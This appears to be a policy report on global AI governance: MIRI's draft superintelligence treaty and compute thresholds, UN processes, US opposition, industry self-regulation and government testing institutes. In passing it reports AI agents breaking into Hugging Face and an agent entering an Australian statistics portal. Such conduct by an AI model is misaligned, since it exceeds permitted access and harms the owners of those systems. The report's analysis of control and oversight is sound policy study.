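Language is the clearest case. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the panel found in its July report that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. It also estimated that over 1,000 languages already have the foundations for proper inclusion in AI systems. Crimes also differ from place to place. A scam in East Africa might use a mobile money service and a local language, so a test built around English emails and credit cards would miss it. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel pointed to the value of countries testing models in their own languages,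 though it did not recommend a particular scheme.

Such tests can be fairly cheap. The Network's multilingual exercise used about 600 prompts in each language on two models, producing about 1,200 answers per language. A fluent speaker who needed two minutes per answer could judge them all in a working week. Writing good local prompts would take longer, but an institute could supply the software and a set of prompts to adapt. Testing a commercial model does not require a supercomputer, because the developer runs the model. The proposed regional processor pools would matter more for countries that want to test or adapt open-weight models themselves.

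Training would have to come first, since a ministry with no technical staff can't tell a sound evaluation from a poor one. The panel's July report suggests lending experts to regulators and building regional institutes. A regional institute would suit the Caribbean well. A developer might ignore a complaint about an unsafe model from Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but a finding shared by a dozen governments would be harder to ignore.

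Institutes could also share results with states that can't produce their own. This is easiest for models already on sale. For unreleased models, AISI and its counterparts rely on access that companies grant voluntarily, and a developer that lets British officials see a dangerous capability may not want 190 other governments to read about it. A workable service might give every state a short statement of the risks and the safeguards to apply, and share the detailed methods only with a smaller group. Small states would then have to trust the institute's judgement, and many will hesitate if it answers to one of the large powers.

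### Slowness, weak texts and authoritarian influence

The UN's record on speed is mixed. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its first report 22 months later. Negotiating the terms of reference and choosing the members took most of that time. Once established, the panel worked quickly, publishing its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the incident. The UN can now supply scientific advice at a useful pace, but it has not shown that it can negotiate rules as quickly, and a framework by November 2027 would be unusually fast.

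Critics also expect any text that suits 193 governments to be vague. CSIS described the resolution that created the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" outcome. Supporters can reply that the General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, as it did when it appointed the panel. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and outvoting the United States would not give anyone authority over American developers. States would have to choose between a weak text that Washington might tolerate and a stronger one that it would ignore. The weaker text might be enough for common definitions and incident reports, which require little of governments, but not for limits on development.

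The worry about authoritarian states is more serious. CSIS notes that many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the panel, while Western governments wanted independent experts to run it. CSIS also asks how non-democratic governments might use their influence. For instance, a government could support "AI safety" rules that require models to suppress criticism of its leaders.

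The UN convention against cybercrime is a useful precedent. Russia proposed it, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start work, with the United States and EU countries opposed. The Assembly adopted the text five years later. Human rights groups and technology companies still fear that governments will use it to pursue dissidents abroad. But the democracies that had voted against the talks took part in them, and won a clause that lets states refuse to help with politically motivated prosecutions. At the final session Iran tried to delete that clause and several other safeguards, and lost every vote. An American boycott of talks on AI would make such votes harder to win.

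## The case for a binding treaty with an international agency

A developer could sign the Paris Call, let a public institute test its models, report every incident promptly and still train a system that nobody can control. Treaty advocates therefore consider voluntary promises too weak. They want a treaty that legally binds states to keep AI below agreed limits, and an international agency that inspects data centres.

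Two nonprofits have been especially persistent in arguing for such limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, has drafted a full agreement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns for governments to restrict the most dangerous AI development. Both worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

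### The argument, premise by premise

The argument below is MIRI's version, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with FLI's view of the companies added.

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues thought that a few more years of progress like the last five could take AI well past human level in nearly every domain.
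2. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values." Automated training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so engineers can't simply write in a safe goal.
3. The harm could be permanent. If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).
4. Companies will not restrain themselves. FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wrote after the summer's incidents that they "cannot be trusted to self-regulate".
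5. No country can stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up.
6. Rival governments will not take each other's word, so each needs a way to check the others and to act if it finds a violation.
7. The limits have to come early. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

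The claims about alignment and catastrophe are the most disputed. The AISI directors' November letter supports the claim about alignment, but many researchers expect to solve alignment in time, partly by having AI do the research. Anthropic has a team working on getting AI to do this research, and OpenAI used to have one. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI able to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. They also cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents from leading AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

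Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so MIRI's conclusion does not depend on disaster being nearly certain. Someone who accepts that threshold could still reject their treaty, because they concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Such a pause would be much less burdensome than the decades-long halt they want the world to prepare for. The case for the longer halt depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

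### Designs for an international body

Much of the vocabulary for these proposals comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It describes four kinds of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers compute and advanced models to work with.

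The UN's scientific panel now does much of what they wanted from the commission, and the institution that the Call for Control requests resembles their governance organisation. They expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult and did not propose a prohibition, but treaty advocates have since gone further.

| Design | Usual precedent | What it would do | Main difficulty |
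|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check that states keep agreed limits | States have to agree on the limits and admit inspectors |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool researchers and compute for work on safety | Companies may refuse access to their models, and the laboratory may draw safety researchers away from them |
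| Single multinational project | Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 | Build the most advanced AI jointly and ban rival projects | One organisation would control the most powerful systems |
| Prohibition above a threshold | Limits on the size of nuclear tests | Stop everyone from training more powerful systems | The world gives up some benefits, and the threshold goes out of date as methods improve |

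A prohibition gives inspectors a rule to check compliance with, but the inspection agency and the prohibition can be established at different times. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency most of its inspection work, took effect in 1970.

The most detailed plan for a single project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access, trade and a share of the profits,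 even if they did not join the project.

Forethought and MIRI want nearly opposite things from a treaty. The project Forethought proposes would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would speed up development, but expects that one well-protected project with a large lead could slow down at the dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. MIRI thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short, and that a multinational team would be as ignorant of how to align superintelligence as a private one.

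### What the fullest draft agreement would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Under the first article, states promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so.

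Article IV sets the limits on training. The numbers are first guesses, which Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise.

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models |

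The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. This would be strict even by the standards of 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the threshold. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

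To make the limits enforceable, Article V requires states to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and put it in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely, while a secret project would need far more chips or a long time.

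That calculation holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with a ninth of the compute, and could train it on the same 16 chips in less than three months. Article VIII therefore also restricts research, including work on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. States would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Under Article IX, officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

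An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections, track newly made chips and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council consented to it. Inspectors would work at declared facilities, and the two powers would use their own intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. If they suspected a secret site, the Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

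A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every Council member, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's rule, the two countries most able to build superintelligence would be the hardest to inspect at short notice. To check on each other, they would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

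The Council also decides by consensus whether a state has broken the agreement. If it finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Force would be a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its target and purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

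These "protective actions" could also target countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right applies before an attack. A treaty also can't remove the Charter's protection from a country that hasn't joined it. The more practical danger is that a government might bomb a nuclear-armed rival based on mistaken intelligence.

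A state could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording that several arms treaties use. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence, so withdrawal would free it from the organisation more than from the ban.

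Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, in case a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that had to give a year's notice could remain bound for eight months after the outsider was ready to train. MIRI would answer that members should stop the outsider instead of leaving the agreement to race it. The better notice period therefore depends on whether enforcement against outsiders would work.

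The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Finke proposes that states set a fixed initial period and create an organisation at its start to work out when development could safely resume.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign any of this. They describe one possible staged route, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and secure lines between their officials. The two countries' new incident channel looks like a small part of that first stage. MIRI's earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* had advised against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation was already out of hand.

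Delay may also have made the draft too weak. The draft mostly limits training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that once AI could automate much of that research, an agreement would have to control the use of models too. According to the AISI directors' letter, AI now does much of that work, so an agreement signed today would probably need more intrusive checks than MIRI proposed a year ago.

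### The binding treaty that already exists

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires each party to ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must protect privacy and equality, give people a remedy when the use of AI violates their rights, assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

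Each party can choose to apply the convention's duties directly to other private companies or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

The convention is not yet in force. The database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification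 counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

The convention would do little to limit frontier development in any case. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a far more powerful model for its own research without triggering the convention's main duties. The convention sets no compute or capability threshold and provides for no inspectors. Its negotiators wanted to protect people from harmful uses of AI, such as a biased welfare system, and it is much better suited to that purpose.

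### Who is asking for a prohibition

In September 2025, scientists and Nobel laureates urged the United Nations to set binding limits on AI (OECD's *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025)). They called for "red lines" set by treaty, national regulators to enforce them and a technical body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, to verify compliance. One proposed line would forbid AI from copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation, according to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*. The appeal set a deadline of the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, governments have not opened negotiations on such a treaty.

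In October 2025, FLI's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They agreed on an aim but left open the thresholds, inspections and penalties that a treaty would need.

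Campaigners increasingly appeal to national interest. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should be able to agree on a ban in principle, because superintelligence would strip every state of its sovereignty. These arguments persuade only governments that expect to lose control of superintelligence. A leader who thinks American or Chinese engineers will control it will see an advantage in building it first.

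By September 2026, legislators in both Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, had not become law by early December. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

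The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI's draft treaty does. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably includes models already on sale. MIRI's draft covers only AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. With definitions this different, two countries could both ban "superintelligence" and prohibit very different things.

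FLI's demands in September were also for national laws. Aguirre asked every country to license developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Governments could start on these measures without waiting for a treaty, but each law would bind only companies within that country's reach.

### Would a world agency concentrate power?

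Officials enforcing MIRI's agreement would need the power to track most of the world's AI chips, decide which research people may publish and shut down data centres. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to silence critics or cripple a rival's industry.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a private company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people could end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. Their draft also contains safeguards. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors could not remove data from a training site, and no state could use protective actions to seize territory or change a government. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions.

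The veto protects the two powers from the agency and from each other, but it gives everyone else much less protection. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the agreement on its own, while other members can only recommend changes. The United States and China could therefore tighten the rules for 190 other countries, or exempt their own projects, without those countries' consent. The draft also provides no independent court where a researcher or company could challenge a decision. A larger Council and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of abuse, but a larger Council would act more slowly if it still worked by consensus.

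Forethought's plan relies on dividing control. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could take ordinary decisions alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Each founder's leaders could switch off the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, so that no government could take the finished system on its own. This protection would matter most if the American government decided to seize the project, but Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible".

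Time limits could be a further safeguard. Finke considers an agreement that expires on a fixed date unless its members vote to extend it, which would force the agency to keep justifying its powers. But developers who expected the vote to fail could spend the final year stockpiling chips and preparing to race.

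## The case against global governance of AI

Opponents of global governance think elected national governments should make the rules for AI. In their view, a central body would be slow and open to capture by rivals, and its early rules could halt development of a useful technology before anyone knew what it could do. They reject MIRI's draft treaty, which would let international officials supervise chips, data centres and research. Most also reject much milder proposals, such as the risk framework that António Guterres wants states to negotiate.

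The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of global AI governance. It rejects international authority over AI but wants cooperation among allies. Supporters of self-regulation would leave most of the rules to the companies. A third group, mostly scholars, thinks governments should focus on making societies harder to damage. These scholars do not share the administration's worries about sovereignty and oppose global governance for other reasons.

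### What the United States has said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed the Security Council in September 2025, just after a Chinese vice minister asked for a central UN role and coordinated technical standards. Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" and said the way forward was in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the UN transcript. He also called worries about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

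The position had barely changed a year later, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. Xinhua's Chinese-language account says he added that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

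Trump's remarks to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November are harder to interpret, because reporters disagree about one word. He opposes "any form of robust regulation" in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, but "any form of globalist regulation" in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). If he said "robust", he was also ruling out strong rules at home. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it matches his September speech and he also said in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

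Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. They are less isolated on the narrower question of who should set controls. Russia told the Security Council in September that each state should determine its own controls, though it also wanted an intergovernmental dialogue based on consensus.

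### Accountability, capture and outdated rules

The democratic argument is probably the administration's best. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international official. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". This is right for many uses of AI. Kenya and Norway don't need to agree on whether schoolchildren may use a chatbot or how a hospital should check a diagnostic tool.

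The argument is much weaker for decisions that developers make before a model reaches either country. In the same speech, Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Those users cannot vote out the government that decides how much testing OpenAI must do.

Some evidence supports the worry about capture. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it American policy to counter Chinese influence in such bodies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's recent diplomacy at the UN as a similar threat. But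 a government worried about capture could also respond by sending more engineers to the meetings. Staying away leaves the drafting to the countries that attend, and it makes China's new organisation in Shanghai more attractive to governments that want help.

Kratsios pointed to nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades, as an example of how fear can stunt a technology. The comparison doesn't support his conclusion very well. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting it, and France was a member when it built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. High costs, national licensing rules and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much more than the agency to hold the industry back. Someone who wants AI to flourish could take this history as a reason to prevent an early disaster.

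Drug control is a better example of a global rule that stayed in force after the evidence stopped supporting it. In 1961 governments put cannabis in the strictest category of the UN's main drug treaty, alongside heroin. They took it out in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, after the World Health Organization advised them that it had medical uses. Limits on AI training could go out of date much faster, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

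Negotiators know ways around this. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every party without a new ratification. However, states must then accept decisions they voted against, which the administration refuses to do. A treaty is likely to fall behind the technology unless its members give up some of their veto power.

### What Washington would accept

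The Trump administration objects to authority above the state but is fairly open to other kinds of cooperation. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, Trump proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said the UN could play a constructive part in such projects. American diplomats said afterwards that they supported work with "like-minded nations" (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). The United States has also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, and it belongs to the Network of AI institutes.

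Most of what the United States offers partners is commercial. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced help with financing American AI systems, a volunteer corps to help developing countries use them, and an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged free-market economies to pursue "innovation sovereignty" together instead of each trying to build every part of the supply chain (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The agent standards could matter for safety, since agents caused the summer's incidents. The other measures would spread the technology but include little guidance on how to test it.

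### A regulator run by the industry

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies understand their models better than any official and can rewrite a rule in weeks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering a self-regulatory body by mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the details from The Information, a technology news site. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of 28 September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, were considering candidates for chief executive, and had not set out any enforcement powers.

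The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by its members, that supervises American brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines and fines firms, and can ban people from the business. But much of its power comes from the state. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

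The planned authority would have none of this support. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and one that never joined would have no obligations. The companies seem to understand the problem, since they first wanted a body under federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough backing within the administration.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. They took it seriously because another accident at any plant could have closed all of them, and because they knew a government regulator could shut down a plant that ignored the institute's findings. After Chernobyl, operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, set up a worldwide association in 1989, which still sends engineers to review plants abroad. An AI authority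 could accept foreign members and auditors in the same way, without a treaty. AI developers also want to avoid a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. But they compete for customers much more directly than power stations do, and a lawsuit already alleges that their leaders' public support for a slowdown is illegal collusion.

The founders do not claim that self-regulation is enough. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Council that the risks now required governments to step in. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The authority looks more like a substitute for a government body the founders couldn't get than an argument against having one. Critics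 such as Bill Gates also think industry policing is insufficient.

### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and their performance on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

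To stop criminals from getting a model's help to make a pathogen, governments would have to control every developer and every downloaded copy of a capable model. A resilient society adds safeguards at later stages. Companies that make DNA check who is ordering which sequences, laboratories test sewage for new diseases, and hospitals stock masks. These measures work whether the model came from California or Shenzhen, and they also help against natural outbreaks.

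The same approach suits hacking. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills by some months, so defenders with access to the closed models have time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar skills. The UN panel's finding that people had neglected basic cybersecurity before the Hugging Face breach also supports the case for resilience.

One difficulty is that institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an AI tool may take just as long to replace its old software, while criminal gangs have no procurement rules to slow them down. Resilience also helps least with the disasters that most worry treaty advocates, because a society can't recover from a disaster that destroys it. The scholars' case is strong for frequent, limited harms, but for rare and irreversible ones it depends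 on whether their doubts about superintelligence are right.

A state can accept the resilience argument and still join international agreements. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and opposed attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors. Someone who agreed with them could support a worldwide incident-reporting system, or UN money to secure hospitals in poor countries, and still reject MIRI's proposed limits on training.

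### A voluntary framework in Washington

The US government exerts much more control over AI in practice than its officials' speeches suggest. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the administration's framework is licensing in practice. In June, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Commerce Department had used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably treat a government request as an order. The Information reported in early November that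 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

This record supports one part of the American argument. A national government with legal authority over a developer can act within days, faster than any UN process. The record also shows that a state can oversee its own developers without waiting for other states to agree.

The administration's own conduct weakens most of the other arguments against global governance. It warns that central control will stifle AI, but it has itself delayed and withdrawn products. Its objection is to other people holding that power, which is a coherent position but differs from opposing control. The democratic argument suffers most, because voters can't judge rules that their government keeps from them. Kratsios promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure for partner countries and that "it's yours", but foreign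 customers have learned that a country can own the data centre and still lose access to the model when an official in Washington restricts it.

### Harms that cross borders

The strongest reply to all three groups is Yoshua Bengio's argument that no state can contain the danger alone. Even if Australia had passed the strictest AI law in the world, OpenAI's agent would have gained access to the statistics portal.

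Defenders of national control can answer that such harm calls for states to cooperate, not for an authority above them. The Trail smelter case is a respectable precedent. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Canada paid compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions. On this view, sovereignty itself obliges the United States to stop its developers' agents from breaking into Australian computers.

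The precedent also shows that the answer depends on the responsible state's consent. The farmers waited more than a decade for a final ruling, and they got one only because Canada agreed to the tribunal. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so a small country attacked by an American agent could usually do no more than complain to Washington or sue the company. That may be tolerable when an agent copies some files, because someone can trace the damage and pay for it, but compensation is no use after an engineered pandemic. For such dangers, opponents of global governance have to rely on each leading state to prevent the harm at its source. The American framework is their best evidence that a state will try, but other countries can't tell how well it works.

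## Can an institute owned by one government be trusted by others?

A country that wants an outside check on the American pre-release framework needs someone it trusts to test the same models. Nearly every organization that can do this belongs to a single government. A health minister in Nairobi who reads that a British or American institute found a model safe has to ask whether the institute would have reported as readily that the model was unsafe, even if that embarrassed its own government.

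### Five questions about neutrality

Nobody can measure neutrality directly, but a foreign government can check the arrangements that protect it.

1. Who appoints the institute's head?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can stop the institute from publishing a finding?
4. Who decides which unreleased models it gets to test?
5. Can outsiders repeat its tests?

The table applies these questions to the British and American institutes and to Singapore's, as an example from a smaller country.

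| Question | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | The government appoints; no law sets a fixed term | The Department of Commerce appoints | A professor at the host university leads it |
| Money | The government, starting with £100 million in 2023 | Congress, which allowed up to $10 million for 2024 | The government, with S$50 million for the host centre |
| Publication | Ministers could block it | The department or the White House could block it | Academic custom favours it, but no law guarantees it |
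| Access | Companies decide, and Washington can overrule them | Companies decide, but its parent department controls exports | Companies decide; its published joint tests used open-weight models |
| Repeatable by outsiders | Its software is public; many tests of unreleased models are not | Tests of open-weight models partly; classified tests no | Mostly, because anyone can download the models |

An institute's source of funding is probably the least informative guide to whether other governments can trust it, since public money also pays for many statistical offices that foreigners trust. All three institutes are weakest on publication and access. None has a legal right to publish over a minister's objection, and none can make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

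Singapore has the best claim to be acceptable to both the United States and China. In April 2025 it hosted about 100 researchers who drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. They came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Singapore's institute has less access to AI models than Britain's AISI. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain's close alliance with the United States probably helped AISI get that access, but it also gives China a reason to doubt what AISI reports.

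### Access by goodwill

Only legislation could give AISI the power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). For now the institute relies on non-binding memorandums that the British government has signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

AISI's access to companies' models was limited at first. In April 2024, five months after leading companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory to have given AISI any access before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

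Anthropic said that by September 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, configurations it never released, and internal security information. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that AISI can still find problems after a launch, but that the developer can change the safeguards most easily before it.

AISI also worked quickly when it got early access to a model, publishing its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Other governments could not test the model themselves at the time, but they had a British account of the danger within a week.

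### The order of 12 June

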